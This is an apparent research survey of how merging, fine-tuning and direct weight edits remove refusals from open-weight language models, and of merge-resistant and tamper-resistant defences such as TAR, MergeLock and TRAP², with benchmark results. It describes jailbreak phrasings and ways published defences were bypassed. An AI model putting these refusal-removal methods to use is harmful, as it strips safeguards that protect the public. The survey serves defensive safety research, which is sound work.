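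The results also depend on α, which sets the balance between the two losses. In a Llama merge with TIES, raising α from 0.3 to 1 cut safe replies from 96.0% to 88.9% without improving accuracy. The method worked almost as well with 200 examples of each kind as with 1,000.

The safety scores may be slightly too high, because the classifier that selected the refusals also graded the merged models. The tests also could not show whether the merged models refused too often. A model that declined every request would get a perfect safety score, and multiple-choice questions might not reveal the problem.

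### Repairing a fine-tuned model

Three other methods come from research on fine-tuning. They repair safety-tuned models that refuse less after being trained on a new subject. The methods also apply to merging, because a repaired model can serve as a donor and each repair is itself a kind of merge.

The simplest is to merge the fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use a weighted average:

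merged weights = (1 − λ) × weights before fine-tuning + λ × weights after fine-tuning

This is the same as adding the fine-tuned model's task vector with a coefficient of λ. In the toy example with refusal and maths scores, this merge took the starting model from (1.0, 0) to (0.6, 0.5), giving up half the new skill to recover half the lost refusals. Real models can do better if damage to refusals grows with the square of the coefficient, as in the approximation by Springer and colleagues.

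Farn and colleagues tested this on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that they had fine-tuned for reasoning, medical advice, programming or using software tools. They chose λ by performance on the new task alone, without safety data. Attack success rates often returned to near their original level, while the models kept or improved their new skills. Merging also restored much of the instruction-following ability that Llama had lost in fine-tuning. The models had at most 9 billion weights, and all the training data was harmless.

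**RESTA** adds refusals back without shrinking the new skill. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, subtract the weights of an unsafe version of a model from those of the safety-tuned one. The difference is a safety vector, which they add to the fine-tuned model:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + γ × safety vector

In the toy example, the maths donor is at (0.2, 1.0). If the unsafe version of the starting model is at (0, 0), the safety vector is (1.0, 0). Adding half of that vector moves the donor to (0.7, 1.0), which restores most of the refusals and keeps all the maths.

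Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets and tested it on three existing sets of harmful questions. Full fine-tuning raised the average share of harmful answers from about 1.5% to 9.2%, and RESTA brought it back to 1.5%. After fine-tuning that trained only a small number of added weights, RESTA reduced the share from 18.6% to 5.1%. RESTA weakened the new skills slightly, and less so after full fine-tuning.

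The repair was less complete in other languages. On harmful questions in Chinese, models trained with parameter-efficient fine-tuning gave harmful answers 55% of the time before the repair and 38% after, compared with 15% for the original Llama. Bhardwaj and colleagues left out answers that their judge, GPT-4, declined to rate. If those were among the most harmful, the true rates are higher.

**SafeMERGE** repairs only some of the layers. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, first subtract a pretrained model's weights from those of its safety-tuned version to estimate the safety directions in each layer. They then project the changes from fine-tuning onto those directions and compute the cosine similarity between the original changes and the projected ones. A low similarity means that fine-tuning has moved the layer away from the safety directions. If it falls below a threshold,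 they blend the layer's changes with those of a second model, which they have trained to refuse harmful requests:

new change = α × fine-tuned change + (1 − α) × safe model's change

Here α sets the fine-tuned model's share of the blend. The other layers keep their fine-tuned weights.

Djuhera and colleagues compared the three repairs on models fine-tuned on school maths problems. They also tried mixing examples of refusals into the maths training data, which avoids the need for a later repair.

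| | Llama-3.1-8B: maths accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B: maths accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.8% | 11.3% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 78.2% | 28.3% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Merging with the earlier version | 77.1% | 13.5% | 65.7% | 17.7% |
| RESTA | 74.2% | 11.9% | 56.3% | 18.3% |
| Refusals in the training data | 77.4% | 12.5% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
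| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

SafeMERGE did best on both measures. RESTA removed nearly all of Qwen's new maths skill, although it had caused little loss of skill in Bhardwaj and colleagues' own tests. Such results depend heavily on the settings, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than competing ones.

SafeMERGE also had an advantage over the other two repairs because it took layers from a model with extra training in refusing. That would explain how the repaired models became safer than the originals. Mixing refusals into the training data was nearly as effective and may be simpler for a developer who trains the donor. SafeMERGE is more useful when training is already finished.

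The similarity test can miss changes that weaken refusals, because projection keeps whatever part of a change lies along the safety directions, whether it strengthens or weakens refusals. In the toy example, a change of (−0.8, 0) only removes refusals, yet it passes with the highest possible similarity because its projection is identical to the change itself. The test may therefore work better for harmless fine-tuning than for donors whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed.

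### Separating conflicting changes

In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent two donors from changing the same important weights. They are a different team from the Ma and colleagues who built SkillSafe-Bench. Their merges start from a pretrained model, and the safety-tuned model is one of the donors.

LED stands for locate, elect and disjoint, the method's three steps. The first step estimates how much each weight matters to a task from the weight's size and how sensitive the model's error is to it. The second keeps only the weights that matter in both the pretrained model and the donor. The third drops any weight selected from more than one donor. For example, if the second step selects weights 1, 2 and 3 from the safety donor and 3, 4 and 5 from the maths donor, the merged model takes weights 1 and 2 from the safety donor and 4 and 5 from the maths donor, and keeps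 the pretrained value of weight 3.

On Mistral-7B, this greatly reduced harmful answers but also removed most of the maths skill:

| Model | Attack success rate | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned Mistral | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| Maths donor | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| Merged by TIES | 62.0% | 59.2% |
| LED-Merging | 16.0% | 50.3% |
| LED-Merging without the third step | 63.0% | 72.9% |

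The merged model solved no more school maths problems than safety-tuned Mistral did before the merge, although its score on a harder maths test rose from 9.7% to 14.2%. Without the third step, the merged model kept nearly all the maths skill but none of the safety (last row). The third step therefore seems to limit the maths gains because it protects refusals by discarding changes that the maths skill needs.

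LED-Merging did better with a programming donor on Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate fell from 21.5% for the safety-tuned model to 14.8%, and the merged model solved 47.2% of a set of programming problems, more than the donor's 33.6%. The paper's summary states that the method preserves 95% of performance, but in a three-way Llama merge it kept only 66% of the maths donor's score. Ma, Liu and colleagues warn that attackers could target the weights the method separates, so a deployed model would need other safeguards.

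### Projecting out the safety subspace

SubSafe-Merge, which Ma and colleagues proposed alongside SkillSafe-Bench in August 2026, removes the part of a donor's task vector that lies in the safety subspace:

merged weights = starting model's weights + λ × (task vector − its part inside the safety subspace)

In the toy example, the safety subspace is the refusal score. The maths donor's task vector is (−0.8, +1.0), so the projection deletes the −0.8 and leaves (0, +1.0). A merge with a coefficient of 0.5 then gives:

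(1.0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, +1.0) = (1.0, 0.5)

Compared with the plain merge, which gave (0.6, 0.5), the projection keeps the same amount of maths and loses no refusals. It would also delete a +0.8 change in refusals, so it prevents a donor from strengthening refusals as well as weakening them.

Ma and colleagues tested the method with refusal-removed donors at a coefficient of 0.6. The adaptive test is their automated search on 50 requests.

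| Starting model | Version | Static test | Adaptive test | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before merging | 20% | 48% | 80% |
| Qwen | Plain merge | 46% | 54% | 80% |
| Qwen | SubSafe-Merge | 18% | 36% | 80% |
| Llama | Before merging | 17% | 22% | not reported |
| Llama | Plain merge | 31% | 34% | 69% |
| Llama | SubSafe-Merge | 18% | 16% | 71% |
| Mistral | Before merging | 48% | 50% | not reported |
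| Mistral | Plain merge | 59% | 68% | 49% |
| Mistral | SubSafe-Merge | 48% | 66% | 49% |

On the static test, all three models returned to about their original rates. The adaptive rate also fell on Qwen and Llama but hardly changed on Mistral. Even on Qwen, stock phrasings succeeded on 76% of requests, the same as before merging. The projection can undo damage from a merge, but it cannot fix a weakness the starting model already had.

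The unchanged maths scores are weaker evidence than they seem. These donors added no new skill, and about 99% of their task vectors, measured by squared length, lay inside the safety subspace. For Qwen, the projection therefore left a task vector about 8% as long as the original. The result was almost identical to the starting model, so it kept that model's maths ability. A harder test would use a donor with both a useful new skill and weakened refusals, like the specialists in Hammoud and colleagues' experiments.

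The method also fails on donors whose changes lie outside the subspace:

| Donor merged into Qwen | Overlap with the safety subspace | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-removed, same recipe as the reference model | 0.99 | 46% | 18% |
| Refusal-removed, another recipe | 0.32 | 62% | 42% |
| General instructions (harmless) | 0.034 | 28% | 29% |
| Refusal-removed by ordinary training | 0.001 | 47% | 45% |

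The last donor is the most worrying, because its merge answered more than twice as many harmful requests as the starting model and the projection hardly helped. Fine-tuning is a common way to remove refusals from models on public hosting sites, so this case is not unusual.

Ma and colleagues also compared SubSafe-Merge with a version of SafeMERGE on Qwen and found no clear difference. Attack success rates were 18% and 17% on the static test and 76% and 74% with stock phrasings, and maths accuracy was 80% and 81%. SafeMERGE had a lower attack success rate under the automated search (24% against 36%), but the difference could be due to chance.

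The tie is weak evidence about the original SafeMERGE, because Ma and colleagues changed the method in two ways. Their version deletes a layer's changes instead of blending them with a safe model's. It also selects the layers that lie most within the safety subspace, whereas the original repairs those that fit its safety directions least. Both methods in the comparison therefore worked by deleting most of the changes from a donor model that had nothing useful to add.

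### Checks for a developer

Before merging, a developer should compare each donor's refusals with the starting model's, using the same harmful requests and the same judge for both. Among the six public Qwen donors that Ma and colleagues examined, this comparison would have identified all five that had really lost their refusals and shown that the sixth had not.

Measuring overlap with the safety subspace is a poor substitute because it misses some of those donors. But it doesn't require running the donor or collecting harmful requests, so it could serve as a first pass over many models.

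The developer needs to test the merged model as well as the donors. Some of Yang and colleagues' TIES merges answered far more harmful requests than either donor, and a saboteur could design a donor to behave well until someone merges it. The tests should include adaptive attacks, because a model can answer few harmful requests in a static test and still be vulnerable.

An adaptive test need not take much effort. On one of the Qwen maths merges, a single stock phrasing succeeded on 74% of requests. But one kind of attack can miss a weakness that another finds, so using at least two kinds is safer.

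The developer should also run every test on the starting model, to avoid blaming the merge for a weakness that was already there. Larger samples make the comparison more reliable. Increasing the sample from 50 requests to 400 reduces the uncertainty around a refusal rate near 50% from about 14 percentage points in either direction to about 5.

Developers should also check what else the merge has changed. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, the merged models kept most of their refusals but lost the ability to grade harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. The main experiments behind the six methods above measured harmful answers and task skills, but not refusals of harmless requests. Developers should also confirm that the merged model is better than the starting model at the new skill, since some repairs work by removing most of what the donor added.

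If the merged model fails the tests, the easiest fix to try is a lower merge coefficient, followed by a different donor or one of the repairs. Any change means running the tests again. If the starting model already had the weakness, a better starting model is needed, because none of these methods has been shown to remove an existing weakness under adaptive attack.

These safeguards depend on the cooperation of whoever merges the models. A person who wants the refusals gone can use a plain merge and skip the tests, and the developer of the starting model cannot require people who download it to use a safer method.

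## Released weights that resist being merged

A developer can alter a model's weights so that the model works normally on its own but performs badly once somebody merges it. Unlike merging methods that preserve refusals, this defence does not need the cooperation of the person merging the model.

These methods are mainly meant to protect commercial interests by stopping people from copying the skill of a published specialist model into their own model without permission. Some of their inventors also mention safety as a motive, but they measure success by how much accuracy a merged model loses, and none of them measured refusals.

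### Different weights, same behaviour

These defences work because many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose a network has one input and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by its weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs.

| | Weight of neuron 1 | Weight of neuron 2 | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
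|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | +1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Neurons swapped | −1 | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original network and the swapped one both return the absolute value of any number. Averaging their weights cancels them out, leaving a network that returns zero for every input. Averaging two unswapped copies would have left the network unchanged.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model merge well partly because their neurons are in the same order. A developer can remove this match by reordering a model's neurons before publishing it.

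### PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier

In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) introduced PaRaMS, which they describe as the first method to prevent merging instead of detecting it afterwards. PaRaMS reorders the neurons in some layers, choosing the order that moves the weights furthest from those of the pretrained model.

PaRaMS also rescales the attention layers, which determine how much each word influences the others. These layers multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys. If PaRaMS doubles a query and halves the matching key, their product stays the same, but they no longer match their counterparts in other models.

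Wei, Yu and Sakuma tested PaRaMS on image classifiers, an image generator and Llama 2. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to classify emotions in text, and it scored 99.8% before merging, with or without PaRaMS. After they merged it with a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, it scored 97.6% without PaRaMS and 21.4% with it.

PaRaMS did much worse against someone who knew how it worked and had the pretrained model. In a test with image classifiers, PaRaMS cut accuracy after merging from 84.1% to 7.1%, but such a user restored it to 80.3%. Setting a random tenth of the protected model's weights to zero reduced the restored accuracy to 64.4% and lowered the protected model's own accuracy by about one percentage point.

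MergeLock changes only the attention layers, but more thoroughly than PaRaMS does. It mixes the queries using a random matrix and applies the inverse to the keys, so the two cancel out, and it treats the other two sets of attention weights the same way (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Model Unmerging*). In one image classifier, fine-tuning alone had moved the query and key weights an average distance of 0.3 from the pretrained model. PaRaMS increased this to 20.1 and MergeLock to 270.3.

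MergeLock's developers tested it on image classifiers and on Flan-T5, a small language model. Without protection, merges of two Flan-T5 models averaged between 79% and 88% on language tasks. When one of the models had MergeLock, the average was almost zero. Their hardest test tried to realign the weights before merging. This recovered at most about 10 points on average for Flan-T5, whereas a similar test on image classifiers undid PaRaMS's protection almost completely. They left large language models to future work.

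Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, tested larger models. Their method, MergeBarrier, transforms the attention layers and replaces calculations in other layers with close approximations. They applied it to versions of Llama-2-13B specialised for following instructions, maths or programming. When they merged the maths model with the instruction model by task arithmetic, accuracy on school maths problems was 62.2% without protection, 59.6% with PaRaMS and zero with MergeBarrier. In their hardest test, fine-tuning the merged model on a small amount of task data restored little of the lost skill.

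All three defences later failed a stronger test. In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) restored merged Qwen2-7B models to average scores of 47% to 49%, compared with 49% without protection, without knowing which models were protected or how. MergeLock's good result in its own paper was therefore due more to the weaker test used there than to the strength of the defence.

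### MergeGuard

Other defences change how the developer trains the model. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, introduced MergeGuard in November 2025. Its first stage fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights:

training loss = error on the task + α × sum of the squared weights

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, which is meant to spread the new skill over many small weights in different layers so that the model does not depend on a few large ones.

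The second stage identifies the layers that matter most to the task and leaves them unchanged. In the other layers, it selects the most significant weights and subtracts their part of the task vector. At the strength Chen and colleagues used, this returns the selected weights to their pretrained values. The model still works because the changes to its remaining weights preserve the skill. Chen and colleagues argue that merging dilutes and disturbs these many small changes, so the merged model loses the skill.

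MergeGuard was tested on an image classifier, an image generator and three language models: Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The language tasks were maths, programming and following instructions. When models were merged by task arithmetic, MergeGuard reduced Mistral's maths accuracy after merging from 75.7% to zero.

According to the paper's summary, MergeGuard reduces merged accuracy by up to 90% and lowers the protected model's accuracy by less than 1.5%, but the full results are weaker. On eight image tasks, it reduced the average accuracy of task-arithmetic merges from 84.5% to 40.3%. The protected models lost an average of 1.8 percentage points when used alone, and more than four points on two of the tasks.

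Chen and colleagues also tried two ways to bypass their own defence. The better one raised average merged accuracy to 64.6%, but the pretrained model already scored 65.1%, so someone using this method would have gained nothing from the specialist. Guo, Zheng and colleagues had more success on a smaller image classifier, raising merged accuracy from 34% to 51%, compared with 67% without protection.

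They also proposed a stronger defence, which pushes the attention weights further from the pretrained model during fine-tuning and then transforms them. Under the same attack, it limited the merged model's accuracy to 27%. The protected model itself lost less than one point of accuracy.

### Training a model to fail when rescaled

Many developers publish an adapter instead of a complete fine-tuned model. An adapter is a small set of weight changes that users add to a pretrained model they already have. PaRaMS and MergeLock are poorly suited to adapters because their transformations cancel out only when applied to the full weights. Chen and colleagues exclude adapters from their study.

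A method called TRAP² covers both adapters and complete models. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, start from the observation that merging usually changes the strength of each model's contribution. Averaging eight adapters, for example, applies each at one-eighth strength. TRAP² therefore trains the weight changes to work at full strength and fail at any other, by minimising:

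error at full strength − c × average error at other strengths

At each step, the method measures the error at full strength and at a randomly chosen higher or lower strength. The constant c sets how much the training rewards error at the other strength.

Jang and colleagues tested TRAP² mainly on image classifiers. In each trial they merged one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones. The table gives average accuracy over eight tasks for one of these classifiers, which scored 42.5% before any fine-tuning.

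| | Without protection | With TRAP² |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter used alone | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 48.3% | 23.1% |
| Merged, then fine-tuned on task data | 56.9% | 45.5% |
| Merged with coefficients learned from task data | 73.8% | 49.2% |

The last two rows are the hardest tests because the person merging the models has examples of the task. Even then, the merged model was only a little better than the classifier before fine-tuning. TRAP² also worked when the researchers fine-tuned and merged complete models. With task arithmetic, it reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 28.5%.

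The evidence on language models is thinner. Jang and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems. The protected adapters did about as well as ordinary ones when used alone, but accuracy collapsed in merges of two adapters across a wide range of coefficients.

### Would this protect safety tuning?

At best, these methods would protect safety tuning by making every merge useless. A merged model that produces gibberish cannot help anyone cause harm. A well-meaning user would also notice gibberish at once, but might not notice that a merged model no longer refuses harmful requests.

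A partial failure would be more dangerous, because a protected model that a merge damaged only slightly might lose its refusals and still be useful. When Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless examples, the models lost refusals but kept most of their other abilities. Nobody has tested whether merging a protected model has the same effect.

TRAP² makes a model fail at the task in its training examples when the strength changes, so using examples of refusals would train the model to stop refusing after a merge. A developer would need to make ordinary skills fail instead, without making refusals fail first.

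The merges in these studies also differ from the ones that threaten safety tuning. Every study assumes that both models come from the same pretrained model and that only one of them has protection. None tests a donor fine-tuned from the protected model itself, although all 120 merges in SkillSafe-Bench used donors made from the safety-tuned starting model.

A donor fine-tuned from the released weights inherits the new order of the neurons. In the two-neuron example, if a developer publishes the swapped network, with weights of −1 and +1, and someone fine-tunes it to −1.2 and +1, averaging the two networks gives −1.1 and +1, which works well. The swap protects the network only from donors that still have the old order.

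The developer of a safety-tuned model has a problem whether or not the pretrained model is public. If it is public, people can use it to undo PaRaMS or MergeLock. If it is not, compatible donors will generally be derived from the protected model, so they will already match it and can still be merged.

Adding a donor's task vector to a safety-tuned model does not directly trigger the failure that TRAP² trains for, because the safety-tuned model's own weights stay at full strength. TRAP² would be better suited to merges that average the tuned model with another model, or blend it with its pretrained version as Hu and colleagues did, because those merges weaken the changes from safety tuning.

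These studies also do not test whether protection makes refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning or direct edits. The closest tests fine-tune a model after merging and measure how much of the specialist's skill comes back. PaRaMS and MergeLock leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is little reason to expect them to make other kinds of tampering much harder. A person who wants to remove refusals could skip the merge and alter the protected model directly. Making a model resist that kind of tampering requires different training methods.

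A more promising approach for safety would be to train refusals to survive a merge. A similar method exists for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify text as a particular model's output. Merging usually removes watermarks trained into a model's weights, but *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* describes a way to train watermarks that survive. It is not known whether the same approach would work for refusals, which involve much more varied behaviour than watermarks.

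### The cost to legitimate merging

These defences block harmless merges along with harmful ones. Users who combine miscellaneous models in the hope of a general improvement would lose little, since Hitit and colleagues found average gains of less than one percentage point. Users who want to add a particular skill would lose more. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that adding maths to a well-tuned model reduces its safety little or not at all, so blocking that merge would bring little benefit.

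MergeLock offers a partial way to let only chosen users merge a model, because its random matrices also work as a secret key. A developer can share the matrices with those users, who can then restore the original weights and merge the model as usual. But any of them could publish the restored model, so the developer would have to decide whom to trust. Wei, Yu and Sakuma leave selective permission to future work, and TRAP² does not offer it either.

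Jang and colleagues found that adding one TRAP²-protected adapter to a merge often reduced accuracy on the unprotected adapter's task as well. They recommend that each protected release carry a warning that it may not work in merges, but these warnings could easily get lost as people copy and modify models.

Some safety repairs are merges. Farn and colleagues restored refusals by blending a fine-tuned model with its earlier version, which weakens the changes made by fine-tuning. A specialist model trained with TRAP² would probably break if blended this way. If it refused too few harmful requests, its users could not rely on this repair and would need to retrain it or ask the developer for a new version.

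## Training and data filtering that resist tampering

Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activity that undermines its safeguards. A developer who expects people to tamper with a released model can train it to make its refusals hard to remove. The developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that someone who removes the refusals gains little. Either would shrink the safety gap that tampering can expose.

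Training methods meant to protect refusals have mostly failed when other researchers tested them. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data has withstood far more fine-tuning, at least in biology. None of the studies below tested merging.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a training method called TAR, short for "tampering attack resistance". The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusals, and then repeats four steps:

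1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy briefly to break its safeguard, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure how badly the safeguard fails in the copy.
3. Measure how well the original model still handles harmless text.
4. Adjust the original's weights to improve both measurements, then discard the copy.

If θ stands for the model's weights, the training looks for the lowest value of:

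λ₁ × average of L_safeguard(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and the average covers different attacks. L_safeguard is high when the safeguard has failed, and L_retain is high when the model has lost ordinary ability. The two λs set the balance between them. The second loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = prediction error on harmless text + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

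The last term is the squared distance between the model's internal activity on harmless text, h(θ), and the activity it had before this training, h(θ₀).

Ordinary safety tuning measures refusals on the model's current weights, whereas TAR measures them after an attack has changed those weights. Suppose one set of weights has a refusal score of 1.0 that drops to 0.1 after an attack, and another has a score of 0.9 that drops to 0.6. Ordinary safety tuning would favour the first set, and TAR the second.

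TAR computes the adjustment that would repair the attacked copy and applies it to the original, because it is impractical to calculate exactly how changing θ would affect the outcome of a whole simulated attack.

The choice of L_safeguard also matters. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximise the attacker's training error. The model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Making the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next word of a dangerous text worked better, and eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack. To protect refusals, they used a loss that rewards the attacked copy for being more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

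TAR was tested mainly as a way to suppress hazardous knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The scores after attack are averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, no defence | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, after attack | Other knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
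| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

RMU, an earlier method of suppressing knowledge, did almost as well as TAR before the attacks, with a score of 31.2% in biology, but the attacks brought that score back up to 64.9%. However, RMU lowered the model's scores on other knowledge by less than two points, while TAR lowered them by about 11 on average.

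TAR did much less for refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary safety tuning. The model's score on a conversation test also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Scrambling the response to harmful text

Two other defences change a model's internal activity directly. **Representation noising** trains the model so that its activity on harmful questions resembles random noise in every layer. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

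**Circuit breaking** adds small sets of weights to several layers and trains them to turn the model's internal activations on harmful text to a right angle from their original direction, so that later layers can no longer use the information they carried. The training also aims to keep activations on harmless text unchanged.

Circuit breaking and representation noising both aim to disrupt the processing behind a harmful answer, so in principle they should be harder to undo than a habit of opening with "I cannot". But in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests of refusals, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate against a circuit-breaking model to 84.8%, higher than the rate for the ordinary safety-tuned version of the same model. The rate reached 74.5% for representation noising, which they tested on an older Llama model.

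### Durability claims under a second test

Qi, Wei and colleagues (December 2024) showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to a test could reverse the conclusion about whether a defence worked. They examined the official models released by the developers of TAR and representation noising.

Researchers reran the original tests of representation noising with the same model, data and software, but shuffled the training examples and repeated each attack five times. The published results fell within the range they found. In some settings, though, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

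TAR's protection could also be undone. The protected model answered about 25% of the biology questions correctly before the attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from TAR's own evaluation, and the most successful run of each raised accuracy above 60%, close to that of the original Llama. An attacker can try several times and keep the best result, so an average over many runs understates the risk.

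The results also changed with the fine-tuning software, small differences in settings, and the format of the questions. An early version of the TAR model scored at chance on the standard biology test, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and graded its full answers. A later version fixed this but was too cautious about harmless biology questions.

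Both methods also seemed to hide knowledge instead of removing it. Fine-tuning on data with no harmful content restored much of what each model had supposedly lost, and for representation noising, 100 harmless examples were enough. A model cannot relearn biology from text that does not contain it, so the information must still have been in the weights.

Qi and colleagues say such defences may still make attacks harder or protect against accidental damage. They want developers to state exactly what a defence withstands, as manufacturers do with safes. One safe rating, for example, certifies only that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

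They tested the claim that TAR withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps. Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field, with developers often reporting resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while the best result in tests by other researchers is several hundred steps.

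### TamperBench

These disputes were hard to settle because each team used its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models, most with 8 billion weights or fewer.

The test covers nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six do so on harmful data in different ways, and one changes the model's internal activity while it runs. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result that lost no more than a tenth of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search sometimes produced models that complied with everything but had lost most of their ability.

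Each answer to a harmful request received a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone offered no protection.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had already defended, including one with TAR and one with circuit breaking. Only two of the five showed any improvement:

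| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst score after tampering | Average after harmless fine-tuning | General ability before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | 0.35 | about 45% |
| CRL, an extension of circuit breaking | 0.87 | 0.26 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | not reported | about 18% |

CRL gave some protection against accidental damage but almost none against deliberate attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model lost more than half its general ability before any tampering. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

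Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences from published descriptions and applied each to three models. Four made almost no difference on the two safety-tuned models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' general ability from around 40% to below 10%, but the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. TAR reduced that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others.

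The defences did better against a weaker attack that used at most 64 steps of fine-tuning and only 2% harmful data. With settings tuned for this attack, a defence called Booster lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This substantially helps a developer worried about careless users whose training data contain a few bad examples. It offers little protection against someone determined to remove refusals, because the same tuned defences still scored at least 0.82 after a full-strength attack.

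### ART

TamperBench concentrates on fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) that defences against fine-tuning also failed against simpler methods that involve no training.

Their defence, ART, applies TAR's idea to direct edits of the weights. At each training step, ART makes a copy of the model and weakens the copy's refusals, choosing the edit that does the most damage. It then adjusts the original so that the edited copy becomes worse at producing harmful answers, while the original keeps giving safe refusals. A developer can use ART alone or on top of another defence.

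The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SEAM is a defence that tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability.

| Defence | After fine-tuning | After a direct edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety tuning | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

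ART reduced the damage from direct edits by 34 points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it helped against both. Even with the best combination, the model answered 43% of harmful requests after one attack and 67% after the other.

On Gemma-3-1B, ART cut the success rate of direct edits from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. ART alone raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11%, but adding it to TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5%.

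These figures depend heavily on the set-up. In another experiment by Kuo and colleagues, with the same Llama model and harmful questions, the success rate of direct edits against TAR alone was 26%, compared with 83% in the table. They conclude that robust protection will probably require removing the harmful knowledge, because knowledge that is only suppressed can be recovered.

### Filtering the pretraining data

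The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) by training language models from scratch on data with certain biology texts removed. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

Checking every document closely would be expensive, so the filter works in two stages:

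1. A simple search looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. More than 90% pass at this point.
2. A small text classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to contain dangerous knowledge. Its training examples included expert-labelled biology texts, so it can keep a harmless article that happens to mention pathogens.

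O'Brien and colleagues tested two strengths of this filter. The stronger version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final phase. The weaker version filtered the main data in the same way but used both the blocklist and the classifier on the final-phase data, removing 5.0% of it. The classifier used about 0.83% of the computing power needed to train a model.

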